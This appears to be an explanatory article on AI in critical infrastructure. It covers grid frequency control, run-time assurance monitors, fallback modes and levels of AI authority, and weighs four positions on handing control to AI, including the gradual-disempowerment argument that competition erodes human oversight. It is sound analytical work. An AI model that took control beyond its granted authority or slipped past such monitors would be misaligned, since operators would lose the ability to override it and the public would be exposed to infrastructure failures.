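# AI in control of critical infrastructure: whether it is ready, and what has been deployed

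## How infrastructure is controlled, and where AI can enter

Critical infrastructure means the systems whose failure would quickly harm a society, such as electricity, water, transport, communications and payments. Machines already make most of the moment-to-moment adjustments in these systems, such as setting steam valves in power stations and controlling water pumps. The dispute over AI in critical infrastructure is mostly about newer software, whose behaviour engineers fitted to data instead of writing it out rule by rule. People who say AI already runs power grids and waterworks and people who say it is nowhere near ready often have different equipment in mind and mean different things by "run".

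### Control loops

Operational technology (OT) is the hardware and software that monitor and control physical equipment, as distinct from office computing. Its basic unit is the control loop. The *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), from the US standards institute NIST, describes the loop's parts. A sensor measures a physical property such as temperature or pressure. A controller compares the measurement with a target value, called the set point, and computes a correction. An actuator, such as a valve, breaker or motor, makes the correction, and the sensor measures the result. In a large office building, for example, when a room's temperature is outside the set points, a controller changes the airflow until the temperature is back within them.

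The rule inside the controller is often short. A very common one takes the error *e*, the gap between set point and measurement, and computes the output *u* as

u = a·e + b·∫e dt + c·(de/dt)

The term with *a* responds to the current error, the term with *b* to the accumulated error, and the term with *c* to how fast the error is changing. An engineer picks the three constants. Anyone who has the constants and a record of the error can work out what the controller did and what it would do in another situation. Conventional automation is control of this sort, using rules or equations that engineers wrote and can inspect, with nothing learned from data.

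In closed-loop control, the controller's output changes the equipment directly, with no person between decision and action. In much other operational technology (OT), a person compares the reading with the desired value and acts on it. In NIST's example, a sensor detects high temperatures in a server room and alerts control-centre staff, who then switch on an extra air conditioner.

Control loops can also be nested, with one loop supplying the set point for another, and their cycle times range from milliseconds to minutes. A slow program can therefore change what the equipment does indirectly, by adjusting the set point of a faster controller. Many proposed uses of AI work this way.

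### The layers of an industrial system

The Purdue model is the usual way to map these nested systems. It sorts devices and networks into levels, from the physical process up to the business office. In December 2025, nine security agencies from seven countries, led by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), used the model to show where AI might fit. The table draws on their guidance, *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025).

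| Level | What is there | AI uses listed by the agencies |
|---|---|---|
| 0: field devices | Sensors and actuators | Source of data for training predictive models |
| 1: local controllers | Programmable logic controllers (small industrial computers) and remote terminal units | Small pre-trained models that detect anomalies, balance loads or help keep a known safe state |
| 2: local supervisory | Control-room systems and operator screens for one process or line | Early signs of equipment faults, with an alert to operators |
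| 3: site-wide supervisory | Data archives and production management for a whole site or region | Maintenance predictions; recommendations to operators |
| 4 and 5: business networks | Office and corporate computing | Language models and agents for workflow; analysis of data exported from OT |

The agencies list both established and potential uses, so the table is not a record of what has been deployed. Nearly every entry produces information for a person to act on. Level 1 is the only level where the agencies describe models whose output might affect the equipment without a person in between, and those models are small and have narrow tasks. The agencies place large language models at the top, where they typically work on data that has already left the plant.

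A supervisory control centre usually covers many distant sites. NIST describes one that polls its field devices at intervals such as 5 or 60 seconds and sends new set points when needed, while the local controller runs the local process. Most intelligent field devices can also act on their own programming, without instructions from the centre. A bad command from the centre does harm through these devices, and they are also the first place an engineer can limit it.

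### Why protective equipment stands apart

When an industrial process can kill people, engineers add protective equipment whose only job is to bring the process to a safe state if a measurement crosses a preset threshold. Chemical plants, refineries and nuclear plants typically use a safety instrumented system, made up of sensors, a logic unit and actuators. NIST notes that such a system is often independent of the ordinary controls, so that a failure in those controls cannot impair it.

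For example, suppose a tank's level sensor sticks at half full and the controller keeps pumping. A protective system that relied on the same sensor would also read half full, and the tank would overflow. A separate high-level switch with its own wiring to the pump would stop the flow whatever the controller computes. Historically, engineers kept safety systems off the control network altogether. Some modern products combine control and safety functions and pass information between them, but the safety part must still meet the same international standard, IEC 61511.

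This arrangement limits the harm that a bad controller, AI or not, can do, provided that the designers foresaw the hazard and the controller cannot change the threshold. Engineers apply a related idea, called run-time assurance, to learned controllers. A simple, verified monitor overrides the complex controller before the system leaves safe limits.

### What happens when a large generator trips

Electricity grids show how the layers work together, and how little of the work people do. A grid has to match supply and demand continuously, and its frequency shows whether it does. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) sets reliability standards for the continent's grids. Its *Balancing and Frequency Control Reference Document* (2021) treats each grid as one large machine, with all the generators turning in step at a nominal 60 cycles per second (60 Hz). When demand exceeds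 supply, the machine slows down and the frequency falls. Generators disconnect unexpectedly every day. NERC works through one event in which the Texas grid lost a 759 MW unit while demand was near 61,900 MW.

In the first seconds, only inertia slows the fall in frequency, as the rotating mass of the remaining generators releases stored energy. NERC calls inertia more of an effect than a control and assigns it the window from 0 to 12 seconds.

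Governors start to respond within milliseconds to seconds. A governor is the speed control on an individual generator. It senses the frequency on the spot and, when the frequency is low, feeds more energy to the turbine, much as cruise control feeds more fuel to a car on a hill. With a typical setting, a "droop" of 5 per cent, a generator would add its whole capacity if frequency fell by 5 per cent, or 3 Hz:

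extra output ÷ full capacity = (60 − frequency) ÷ 3

A fall of 0.06 Hz therefore makes a generator raise its output by 2 per cent of its capacity, if it has output to spare and ignoring the small dead band in which governors do not respond. In the Texas event, the governors supplied about 581 MW. Electric motors turn more slowly at low frequency and draw less power, which accounted for the other 178 MW. Frequency settled 0.118 Hz below its starting point. NERC gives a time frame of 10 to 60 seconds for this stage, which is called primary control.

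The grid is now stable but still slow, because governors arrest a decline without reversing it. Over the next 1 to 10 minutes a control-centre program, automatic generation control, brings the frequency back. It computes how many megawatts the area is short, a figure that engineers call the area control error:

area control error = −10 × B × (actual frequency − scheduled frequency)

Here *B* is an estimate of how strongly the area responds to a change in frequency, in megawatts per 0.1 Hz. If the Texas operator had set *B* at −643, the value implied by the event, the error would be −10 × (−643) × (−0.118), or about −759 MW, which is the size of the lost unit. The program then signals generators to raise their output until the error is gone, using measurements that typically refresh every two to six seconds. Grids that trade with neighbours add a term for the difference between actual and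 scheduled flows between them, but the arithmetic is still simple enough to check with a pocket calculator.

Human dispatchers work alongside this program and continue after it has acted. They call generating stations, arrange power purchases and sales, and adjust plants' output so that the automatic system can raise or lower it again. From about 10 minutes to several hours after the event, they deploy reserves and then rebuild them in case another unit fails.

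Under-frequency relays are the last resort, and they act without waiting for dispatchers. Each relay cuts off a block of customers within seconds or less of the frequency falling to a preset value. Britain's relays operated on 9 August 2019 after lightning struck a transmission line. *National Grid Power Outage Report Published*, a summary of the grid operator's findings by the consultancy TNEI, reports that the Hornsea offshore wind farm lost 737 MW, the Little Barford gas plant lost 641 MW, and small local generators lost about 500 MW. The combined loss exceeded the automatic reserve the operator had scheduled, according to the UK Energy Research Centre's *What happened on August 9th*. Relays disconnected 1.1 million customers within 80 seconds of the strike, according to Networks.online's *What can we learn from August 9th?*

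Frequency was back near 50 Hz, the British standard, within 10 minutes. UKERC's *What happened to our electricity system on Friday August 9th 2019?* suggests that the relays saved the system from complete collapse. Operators restored all demand within 90 minutes, but the *Great Britain power system disruption review* by E3C, the government's emergencies committee, recorded effects on transport that lasted much of the day.

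None of these automatic steps is new or needs anything learned from data. Grid operators have relied for decades on machines that act before a person could approve the action. Governors were the first form of frequency control, and older governors are mechanical devices with slack in their moving parts. NERC's current method of scoring how well areas keep their balance dates from 1997.

### Kinds of automation and AI

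Arguments about AI and infrastructure involve five kinds of software, and evidence about one is weak evidence about another. Governors and generation control are conventional automation. Numerical optimisation also follows equations that engineers wrote, but it searches many possible answers for the best one. NERC's *Frequency Response Standard Background Document* (2012) lists economic dispatch, a standard example of numerical optimisation, among the slower forms of frequency control. In its simplest form, economic dispatch minimises the total cost of generation while matching output to demand and keeping every plant within its capacity. If demand is 400 MW and there are two 300 MW plants, one costing $20 per megawatt-hour and the other $50, the program assigns 300 MW to the cheaper plant and 100 MW to the other. Real problems have thousands of variables, but an engineer can still read the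 objective and the constraints.

Forecasting models use classical statistics or machine learning to estimate quantities such as tomorrow's demand or the next hour's wind. A forecast does not itself move equipment, and governors and reserves make up the difference when it is wrong. But if the forecast feeds an optimiser whose results go directly to the generators, the forecasting model becomes part of the control system.

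A learned controller chooses the actions itself. Its developers fit its behaviour to data or simulation, often by reinforcement learning, in which an algorithm tries actions in a simulator, receives a score, and adjusts the numbers inside a model to make high-scoring actions more likely. Like the three-term rule above, the controller takes in measurements and puts out commands. But it may have many thousands of fitted numbers instead of three constants, and an engineer can't tell from reading them what the controller will do under conditions the simulator never produced.

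Language-model agents are large language models connected to tools that let them take actions. They can work from written instructions and reports that no conventional controller could use. They can also respond differently to identical situations because, according to CISA and its partners, developers usually build some randomness into the output. Testing an agent therefore means estimating how often it acts correctly, whereas a test of a governor can establish whether it gives the one correct response for a given setting and frequency error.

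### What counts as AI

How much AI is already in control of infrastructure depends heavily on how AI is defined. The agencies use the definition in US law (15 U.S.C. 9401(3)), under which AI is a machine-based system that can, for objectives set by humans, make predictions, recommendations or decisions "influencing real or virtual environments". They include ladder logic (the simple if-this-then-that programming of industrial controllers) and one class of safety instrumented systems as AI that does not involve machine learning.

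By that definition, automatic generation control is AI, because people set the objective and a machine computes the error and decides how to adjust power stations' output. AI would then have been controlling grids, water pumps and factory lines for decades, mostly without incident. If AI means only software that learned its behaviour from data, there were no AI controllers in the Texas sequence as NERC describes it.

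Their label "AI-enabled OT system" is even broader. It covers any OT system or network with at least one AI component, so a plant with a model that predicts bearing wear qualifies even if the model has no connection to the controls. A survey that counted such plants would show how widely AI is used but almost nothing about whether it controls equipment.

A security agency has reason to use the broad definition, because a badly written ladder-logic routine can also flood a town. The agencies acknowledge that definitions vary between jurisdictions, and they aim most of their advice at machine learning, language models and agents because, they say, these raise more complex safety and security problems. But a count made under the broad definition doesn't show that learned systems are safe in control, or that they have already taken over.

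### Authority and fallback

Knowing the kind of software still leaves open how much it may do. Four levels of authority cover most cases.

- It advises. The system produces a forecast or recommendation, and a person decides whether to use it. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), a white paper from the operator of the Texas grid, describes decision support of this kind, with machine learning giving control-room staff real-time recommendations.
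- It acts on approval. The system prepares an action and carries it out once a person agrees, as when control-room software at a water utility proposes starting a second pump and waits for the operator to confirm.
- It acts within limits. The system acts without asking, inside a range that people have set and that something else enforces. An office building's controller can adjust the airflow all day in this way, between a minimum and a maximum that the building's engineers fixed.
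- It acts alone. Nobody approves the action, and no outside limit confines it before it takes effect. NIST's example of a rail control system includes a command that stops a train before it enters a flooded section of track.

Only the ERCOT example involves machine learning; the others are ordinary automation. A system's authority is separate from its sophistication, and in conventional practice simpler systems tend to have more authority to act on their own. An under-frequency relay, for example, is allowed to black out a neighbourhood without human approval because it does one thing at one threshold and engineers can test it thoroughly. Giving a learned controller the same freedom would depart from that practice.

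Speed also limits where human approval is possible. A dispatcher has time to approve a plan for the next hour, but a governor responds too quickly for anyone to approve its actions, so an AI system in that position would have to act within limits or alone. Describing a system as advisory can also be misleading if its advice goes to another program or to an operator who accepts every suggestion. The system's actual level of autonomy depends on the whole chain from the model's output to the valve.

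An assessment of any deployment should also identify its fallback, meaning the simpler controller, manual mode or safe state that takes over when people switch the AI off or stop trusting it. NIST recommends that OT be able to step down in stages, from full automation to an emergency mode in which operators do more, and then to manual operation. CISA and its partners likewise want AI-enabled processes to be able to revert to traditional automation or manual control.

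How well a fallback works depends on the process. If a model that schedules maintenance fails, planners can go back to scheduling by the calendar and lose some money. If a building's learned controller fails, the building can return to fixed set points within minutes, and the occupants may not notice. People are too slow to balance a grid second by second, so an AI controller doing that job needs a conventional controller that is already running or ready to take over at once, and something that detects the failure and makes the switch. If that backup fails too, the relays disconnect customers.

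## Four positions on giving AI control

People who write about AI in infrastructure mostly argue for one of four positions:

- Companies are already putting AI in charge, whether or not it is ready.
- AI is ready to control equipment, so long as hard limits confine it.
- AI should advise, while people and conventional automation keep control.
- No present method can justify giving AI a function whose failure kills people.

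The position that companies are already handing control to AI is mainly about what is happening, while the other three are about whether AI is ready. Someone can believe that companies are doing this and that they shouldn't, as several of the people below do.

### Companies are already putting AI in charge

Robert Lee runs Dragos, a firm that protects industrial control systems from cyberattack. In the firm's *Preparing Critical Infrastructure for the AI Revolution* (2026), he writes that companies have long used machine learning for modelling and weather forecasts, which did not worry him much because people still made the critical decisions. Now, he writes, early adopters are putting AI controllers directly into operations. He reports "serious conversations, and some early deployments" in which AI agents make decisions at battery farms, solar farms, wind farms and mines.

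Lee blames pressure from chief executives, boards and investors, who want lower costs and don't want to fall behind competitors. This pressure leaves less time for testing and leads companies to trust new vendors. He thinks companies would adopt the same products more slowly if they weren't called "AI".

Lee worries that an AI vendor could collapse and a plant that depends on its software would suddenly have to run without it. He also fears that investigators won't be able to work out why something went wrong. After a tank overflows, they need to know what the sensors read and what the controller commanded, and Lee says too many organisations already fail to monitor their industrial networks. If the controller was a learned one and nobody logged its inputs, investigators would have very little evidence.

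Dragos sells monitoring software for this purpose, and Lee recommends it in the same piece. He names no company or site that has handed over control. His commercial interest is a reason to ask him for names and numbers, but it doesn't justify dismissing him, because he sees inside his customers' plants and few other commentators do.

The research and advisory firm Gartner (2026) predicted in February 2026 that misconfigured AI will shut down national critical infrastructure in a G20 country by 2028. In its example, a predictive model misclassifies ordinary demand as instability and cuts off power to whole regions. Gartner's analyst Wam Voster thinks the cause may be a well-intentioned engineer's flawed update script or misplaced decimal. He argues that AI makes such slips worse because even a model's developers can't always predict how a small configuration change will alter its behaviour.

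This forecast would be hard to check. Gartner's announcement includes no probability or method, and it doesn't define a shutdown, so a blackout in one city might or might not count. A misplaced decimal can also disrupt conventional automation. If the Texas grid operator had entered −64.3 instead of −643 for *B* in the area control error, its program would have computed a shortfall of 76 MW instead of 759 MW and restored the frequency more slowly. An outage would therefore support Gartner's point about opaque models only if investigators traced it to a learned model. Gartner sells the research behind the forecast to its clients.

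Other security specialists share the concern. In Network World's *AI will likely shut down critical infrastructure on its own* (2026), Flavio Villanustre, the security chief of LexisNexis Risk Solutions, calls board members who seek savings from AI "incredibly reckless". Matt Morris, a consultant, gives the example of an AI system monitoring a pressure valve whose normal readings creep upward. The system may treat the change as noise, where an experienced manager would suspect a fault. Sanchit Vir Gogia, an industry analyst, argues that any AI that influences a physical process, even indirectly, has become part of the control system and needs safety engineering. By his standard, much more AI is already in control than a list of AI controllers would include. But nobody quoted in the article counts deployments or names a plant.

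A more general argument is that competition will make companies delegate decisions to AI before it is ready, even if no one has concluded that it is safe. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) makes this argument about the whole economy. As AI gets better and faster at decisions about investment, supply and resources, firms that delegate to it gain on firms that keep strict human oversight, and the cautious firms may eventually become uncompetitive. Investors move their money to the firms that delegate. Companies also stop training people for work they expect to automate, which makes the change harder to reverse.

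Battery farms are a good example. Their owners make money by charging when power is cheap and discharging when it is expensive. If one owner has a person approve every change while a rival lets software react at once, the rival will catch short price spikes that the first owner misses. After a few bad quarters, the first owner's board will ask why it pays for the approvals. If the company then lets its operators go, it loses the people who could run the site when the software fails. Lee asks companies whether they can still run their sites without the software.

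The argument is weaker for other infrastructure. A water company with a regional monopoly doesn't lose customers to a less careful rival. *AI for the Grid*, from the Washington think tank CSIS (the Center for Strategic and International Studies), describes grid planners, regulators and utilities as historically risk averse and expects them to integrate AI slowly unless policymakers push. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual-disempowerment scenarios, points out that they all assume uninterrupted progress in AI. If progress stalled while AI systems still needed checking, firms that dropped the checks would soon lose their advantage.

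An inventory showing that the systems in question can't change anything would be evidence against the claim that AI is already in charge. *Vom Assistenten zum autonomen Agenten*, from the German publisher Haufe, describes one such system. The Fraunhofer research institute IOSB-AST built an AI "agent" for grid control rooms, but in the pilots it can only read data, so it is in effect an assistant. A pilot in grid planning, a less sensitive field, lets AI write into the planning data. Haufe advises checking whether a system can write as well as read, whatever it is called.

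Surveys also suggest that AI has a limited role so far. CSIS cites the International Energy Agency's finding that 70 per cent of grid operators used AI for asset management and planning, but only 23 per cent used it in daily operations such as forecasting demand. This finding is hard to reconcile with Gartner's statement that modern power networks rely on AI for real-time balancing, unless "AI" includes conventional automation. The finding doesn't contradict Lee, whose examples are mines and individual battery, solar and wind farms, because the owners of such sites can adopt an AI controller without the grid operator doing so.

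### AI is ready to control within hard limits

Industrial vendors make the most public case for letting AI control equipment, and they have a commercial interest in it. GE Vernova, which sells software to grid operators, says in *AI Enters the Power Grid Control Room* that changing weather, variable supply, small local generators and new kinds of demand have "overwhelmed traditional grid management practices", and it recommends automation with machine learning. Its *AI at the Helm* adds stability, resilience and efficiency as reasons. Siemens Energy, which sells control systems for power plants, puts more weight on the limits. Its representative Mark Robens argues that AI in power plants depends on trusted control (Larson, 2026, *Trusted Control Is the Foundation for AI in Power Generation*).

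The argument from complexity is strongest for virtual power plants, in which software coordinates many small devices, such as home batteries, car chargers and thermostats, so that they act together like a power station. Nobody could approve each change individually, since spending ten seconds on each of a million thermostats would take almost four months without sleep. CSIS goes further and says that only recent advances in AI make such coordination possible. Supporting that claim would require a comparison with conventional optimisation, which already handles thousands of variables.

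Speed matters for similar reasons, since some corrections have to come within seconds. Advocates also point to human error, such as the misplaced decimal of Gartner's imagined engineer. Companies that run driverless taxis are committed to a version of this position, because they let a learned system drive with nobody at the wheel. They commonly argue that human drivers make too many mistakes.

None of this would be much comfort if the AI could do anything it liked, so the limits are essential to the position. With run-time assurance, engineers only have to prove that the monitor will step in soon enough, whatever the learned controller does. Suppose a learned controller fills a water tank. The monitor closes the inlet valve as soon as

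*h* + *r*·*t* ≥ *H*

where *h* is the current level, *r* the fastest rate at which the tank can fill, *t* the time the valve takes to close and *H* the height of the wall. If the wall is 10 metres high, the level can rise by at most 1 centimetre a second and the valve takes 60 seconds to close, the monitor must act at 9.4 metres. The tank then can't overflow, provided that the level sensor and the valve work. An engineer can check this without knowing anything about the learned controller.

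The example is favourable because a single measurement reveals the danger and stopping is safe. Neither is true of every system. A monitor for a self-driving car has to locate pedestrians and may need machine learning to do so, in which case it has the same problem it was meant to solve. An electricity grid has no equivalent of closing the valve, because a shutdown is the accident the monitor is meant to prevent.

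Limits on single devices can also fail to prevent problems caused by their combined effect. Suppose the software behind a virtual power plant switches on a million air conditioners at once, each drawing 1 kilowatt. Every home stays within the temperature range its owner chose, but demand jumps by 1,000 MW, more than the 759 MW that the Texas grid lost in NERC's example. The designers would also need to limit the total.

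Vendors' white papers tend not to mention what evidence would weaken their case. Accidents in which the equipment stayed within its limits would have to count against it, since they would show that the engineers had drawn the limits around the wrong hazard. So would failures of the monitor and controller together, perhaps because both relied on the same sensor. The case would also be weaker if conventional controllers achieved the same savings, because then there would be no reason to take the extra risk.

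### AI should advise

Grid operators and their standard-setters mostly want AI to inform decisions, not make them. In a 2024 white paper on AI in real-time grid operations, NERC acknowledged that AI was already being used this way but wanted the human operator to have the final input. ERCOT describes decision support for its control room that fits this position. CSIS reports that grid operators surveyed by the International Energy Agency were sceptical about relying on AI for critical decisions and preferred software in advisory roles.

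Part of the reasoning is that AI can provide many of the benefits by giving advice, without having authority. For example, a power line can carry less on a hot, still day than on a cool or windy one, but operators have traditionally used a fixed, cautious rating. When a line reaches its rating, they have to run expensive plants nearby instead of cheap ones further away. CSIS puts the cost of such congestion in the United States at over $20 billion a year. AI models can estimate each line's real capacity from detailed weather data. Operators can use the estimate, check it against other evidence or ignore it, and they can save money without letting the model operate a switch.

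Duke Energy, a large American utility, has applied the same division of labour to planning. Before a new power plant can connect, the utility has to study how the plant would affect the grid. Duke's engineers now use AI agents to prepare data for these studies and run parts of them, according to T&D World's *AWS, Duke Energy Use AI Agents to Accelerate Interconnection Studies*. Conventional simulation software still calculates the physics, and engineers make every final decision. Amazon Web Services, which sells the agents, says they have cut data preparation from about two weeks to hours. A mistake in a study would usually surface long before construction, so the project is little evidence of how agents would perform in a control room.

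People in a control room may also know things that no model receives as input, such as that a crew is working on a line or that a farmer has just phoned about a fire. Someone also has to answer for the decision afterwards. Operators also have an interest, though not a commercial one. The public blames them for blackouts and rarely thanks them for cheaper dispatch, so they have reason to be more cautious than a neutral party.

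"Final input", however, can mean either that the operator must approve each action or that the operator can only override the AI, whose choice otherwise takes effect. If a model wrongly recommends cutting power to a neighbourhood at three in the morning and no operator responds, the power stays on only if approval was required. But requiring approval delays action when the model is right and time is short.

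In HSToday's *Critical Infrastructure and the AI Control Problem*, Mark Bailey, who teaches at the US National Intelligence University, says he wants AI to augment traditional controls rather than replace them, with manual overrides, independent monitoring and clear fallback procedures. He says putting a person "in the loop" isn't enough, because the whole system has to let human judgement override machine speed when it matters. His position allows AI more freedom than requiring approval for every action.

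The main problem for the advisory position is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence contradicts it. Experiments and incident records could show that operators approve nearly everything, including recommendations they had the evidence to reject. In that case the AI would be in control, and the operator would only take the blame. The position would also be weaker if AI that acted on its own within limits had fewer accidents than AI that needed a person's approval. A good record of operators catching bad recommendations would support it.

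### No present method can justify handing over functions whose failure kills

Safety engineers mostly object that nobody can show AI fails rarely enough, not that it fails often. Anyone who wants to operate a dangerous system normally has to show first that it is unlikely to do harm. *A brief update on inevitable doubt* (Strigini, 2025) calls rules that require this "sensible regimes". The required failure rates are tiny for the most dangerous functions. Strigini recalls that in the 1980s the software-reliability researcher Bev Littlewood questioned Airbus's claim that its computer-controlled flight system had a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight. Littlewood asked how the company had turned that requirement into a fact.

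Testing alone can't show that a critical system will fail rarely enough, since nobody can fly billions of test flights first. Engineers of conventional systems have therefore also relied on understanding how they work. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) argues that assurance requires a nearly complete understanding of how critical components behave, and that this is infeasible for AI. If a governor and a learned controller each run for a year without a fault, an engineer can also examine the governor's mechanism and explain why it will respond correctly next year. The evidence for the learned controller is mainly the year's record, which is almost no help in judging whether it will fail less than once in a thousand years.

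Engineers usually justify a dangerous system with a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular environment. In *Quick Look At Redefining Safety*, the safety engineer Koopman (2025) asks who or what takes over when an autonomous system leaves that environment. In a conventional plant, the operator on shift often takes over, so a company that removes the operator to save money also removes this fallback.

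Koopman also thinks the car industry's safety standard is too low. The industry defines safety as the absence of unreasonable risk, which in his view means only that a car isn't dangerous enough to recall. He compares this to calling food non-toxic when people want to know whether it is edible.

Some policy researchers have taken up the engineers' argument. *Making Machine Learning Safe for the World*, a March 2026 report from the New Lines Institute, looks for models that are reliable, that people can interpret, and whose internal workings people can intervene in while they run. It finds that state-of-the-art machine learning does not meet this standard. It argues that language models keep getting higher benchmark scores without matching gains in real-world reliability or performance guarantees. In support, it cites the National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications*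 (2025), which contrasts machine learning with decades of safety engineering for physical systems and calls the results of that engineering impressive. CISA and its partners likewise warn against letting language models make safety decisions for industrial equipment.

Critics can reply that the standard is impossibly high and that conventional systems never met it either. Littlewood's question was about flight software that engineers had written by hand. Strigini notes how safe scheduled air travel has been, even though sceptics doubted its reliability figures. No one demands a one-in-a-billion guarantee from the people AI would replace, either. Safety engineers can answer that aircraft designers had other evidence, including an understanding of their own software, and that human mistakes are at least familiar. That answer is fair for aircraft, but less convincing where the human operators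 have a poor record and the AI would only have to do better than them.

The position is also less absolute than it sounds. Strigini says that formally writing out the argument for an outlandish claim may show that a similar claim can be proved, usually a more modest one supported by new evidence. *Can We Make Machine Learning Safe for Safety-Critical Systems?* (Dietterich, 2025) proposes ways to fit machine learning into ordinary safety engineering. Developers would collect data for specified scenarios, quantify the remaining risk, and have the system detect anomalies, near misses and departures from the conditions they designed it for. Dietterich treats design as never finished, which fits poorly with any approval process that certifies a product only once.

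A method that established a sufficiently low failure rate in advance would count against the safety engineers' position, especially if experience later confirmed the rate. Neither a better benchmark score nor a few years of trouble-free operation would count against it.

### Which positions fit together

Much of the public argument comes from treating evidence for one position as evidence against another. Companies already use AI controllers, but they can deploy a controller before it is ready, so evidence about deployment doesn't show whether AI is ready, or vice versa.

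Bailey openly combines two positions. He writes that utilities already use AI to balance loads and route power, but that AI should only augment traditional controls. NERC's white paper combines the same two positions. Gartner, despite its alarm, doesn't ask companies to keep AI from controlling infrastructure. It wants authorised operators to have an override "even during full autonomy", a realistic simulation of the whole system for testing changes, and a quick way to undo them. That is close to the vendors' position. Lee also asks mainly for the testing and monitoring that engineers have historically applied to control systems.

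The New Lines Institute disagrees with Lee and Gartner about how much control AI already has, as well as about whether it is ready. It thinks machine learning has had a limited economic effect partly because organisations have found it difficult or impossible to integrate into safety-critical systems. If that is right, AI controls little critical infrastructure, because it isn't ready.

Safety engineers and vendors disagree less than they appear to. Bloomfield and Rushby don't trust the AI component, but they would accept a system in which simpler, well-assured components guard it. A vendor may therefore satisfy them by guarding its learned controller with a properly verified monitor. Their objection covers only functions whose failure can kill people, so it doesn't rule out a learned controller for an office building's airflow.

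The sharpest conflict is between letting AI act within limits and restricting it to advice, because only the first lets an AI's output reach the equipment without a person in between. One company can still do both in different places, for example by letting AI control home batteries automatically but requiring human approval for transmission lines.

### The questions on which they part

Some of the disagreement is about how well AI performs, especially in the rare emergencies when infrastructure most needs good control. Vendors and grid operators both have a stake in the answer, because an AI that performs poorly is no use even as an adviser. Safety engineers would care less about its average performance than about its worst cases.

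Safety engineers differ from nearly everyone else over proof, asking whether anyone can show in advance that a dangerous failure is rare enough. The vendors' best reply is that a simple monitor makes this proof unnecessary. That depends on whether the monitor can detect the danger without machine learning and has a safe state to fall back on.

Those who want AI only to advise are relying on human operators to catch its errors. If a tired operator who is used to good recommendations from the AI would approve a bad one, requiring human approval adds delay and little safety. But there is much less reason to remove the approval step if operators do catch the errors.

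It also matters whether failures stay local. A limit on each battery or pump protects that piece of equipment, but many companies may buy the same model, which could then make the same mistake at all of them at once. One error could cause the national shutdown Gartner forecasts only if it spread in this or a similar way.

Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to reward companies that hand over control to AI early, and Lee says boards are already pushing for this. Whether boards succeed depends on what regulators require before a company may connect an AI to the controls, and on whether anyone checks that the company has met those requirements.

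## What AI does on electricity grids

Grid companies mainly use AI to forecast, to spot failing equipment and to help staff get through documents. A person usually decides what to do with the results. AI that acts without human approval is more likely to be found outside the control room, in batteries, household appliances and the equipment that regulates voltage on local lines. Even there, much of what vendors call AI is a machine-learning forecast fed into an ordinary optimisation program.

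### A baseline from 2024

In 2024 NERC asked 47 respondents how far they had got with various uses of AI, on a scale from 0 (will not use) to 5 (in production). Load forecasting (predicting demand) averaged 2.83, and at least a quarter of respondents had it in production. Generating switching orders averaged 1.08, and nobody was past testing. These orders are the written sequences in which staff open and close switches, for example to isolate a line before a crew works on it, and a wrong step can energise a line that people are touching.

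Scores for load forecasting vary widely around the average. If all 47 answered and 12 of them were in production, the other 35 averaged about 2.1.

The sample is too small to give precise estimates. Even if NERC had picked its respondents at random, 12 out of 47 would be consistent with about 15 to 40 per cent of the industry having AI load forecasts in production. No respondent had gone past testing AI with switching orders, but that would be consistent with as many as 6 per cent of companies having done so. Companies with an AI project also have more reason to answer a survey about AI, which would make adoption look higher than it is. The survey is two years old, so it missed the language-model assistants that grid companies began trying in 2025.

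### Forecasting

Large power stations can take hours to start, so operators use forecasts of electricity demand, or load, to decide today which stations they will need tomorrow. Developers train a forecasting model on years of records of temperature, time of day, day of the week and the demand that followed. In *AI in Grid Operations and Planning*, a presentation for New England's grid operator, Zheng called load forecasting the most successful use of AI in grid operations. *Adoption of AI in the Utility T&D Sector* (Stewart, Yockey and colleagues, 2025), a study from Idaho National Laboratory, reports that machine learning now often beats the classical statistical models that utilities used before.

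Forecasting suits machine learning partly because every forecast can later be checked against what happened. An hourly forecast can be scored 8,760 times a year, so a drop in accuracy is soon noticeable. By contrast, a model that handles emergencies might get a handful of real tests in a decade.

PJM runs the grid across much of the eastern United States. In *Insights from PJM Interconnection's Exploration of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), it reported "enormous potential" from its AI trials but didn't expect to realise all of it immediately.

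A 2025 white paper from ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, describes two machine-learning forecasting tools for its staff. One predicts how much energy the grid's batteries will hold, in total and battery by battery. This matters because a 100 MW battery holding 50 MWh can run at full power for only half an hour. The other predicts the demand of large flexible loads, which are customers such as bitcoin mines that can cut their consumption at short notice. Both tools update every hour and cover the next two hours in five-minute steps, and the next day and week hour by hour.

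The main forecast is the average of seven models, and a separate neural network provides an additional forecast for some extreme weather. Averaging helps only as far as the models make different mistakes. If each model's typical error is *s*, and *r* is the correlation between any two models' errors, the typical error of the average is

s × √((1 + 6r) ÷ 7)

The average is off by only 0.38*s* if the models' errors are unrelated (*r* = 0), but by 0.91*s* if they are closely related (*r* = 0.8), which is hardly better than one model. Models trained on the same records tend to make the same mistakes, especially in weather the records don't contain.

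A forecast that feeds directly into a dispatch program is part of the control system, and its errors can be large. A 2 per cent error when demand is 61,900 MW is about 1,240 MW, more than the 759 MW unit that Texas lost in NERC's example. Operators usually have more time to correct a forecast than to replace a failed power station, and they can switch back to an older statistical forecast or call on reserves.

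### Spotting faults and failing equipment

Utilities collect far more measurements than people can watch. Some grid sensors report 30 times a second, and AI can pick out patterns in that data that a fixed alarm threshold would miss. Stewart and colleagues write that researchers and utilities have explored using AI to locate faults, inspect equipment from drone photographs and detect cyberattacks, among other uses.

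Some of these systems are past the trial stage. Austin Energy, a city utility, announced full deployment of an AI wildfire-detection system in 2024. Pacific Gas and Electric, in California, has used outage predictions to position crews before a storm. In both cases people use the AI to decide where to look or go. If it fails, the utility still has patrols, ordinary alarms and calls from customers.

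Wildfire detection can come closer to controlling the grid. Stewart and colleagues write that when a model flags a high fire risk, "the system can trigger corrective actions" such as cutting power to a line. They don't specify whether a person has to confirm, so it's unclear how much authority the model has. A false alarm takes a few minutes of an operator's attention if the model only sends an alert, but it can cut off a hospital or the pumps that firefighters need if the model opens the breaker itself. Utilities already cut power deliberately in dry, windy weather because a blackout is better than a fire that kills people, so an automatic shutdown could still be reasonable.

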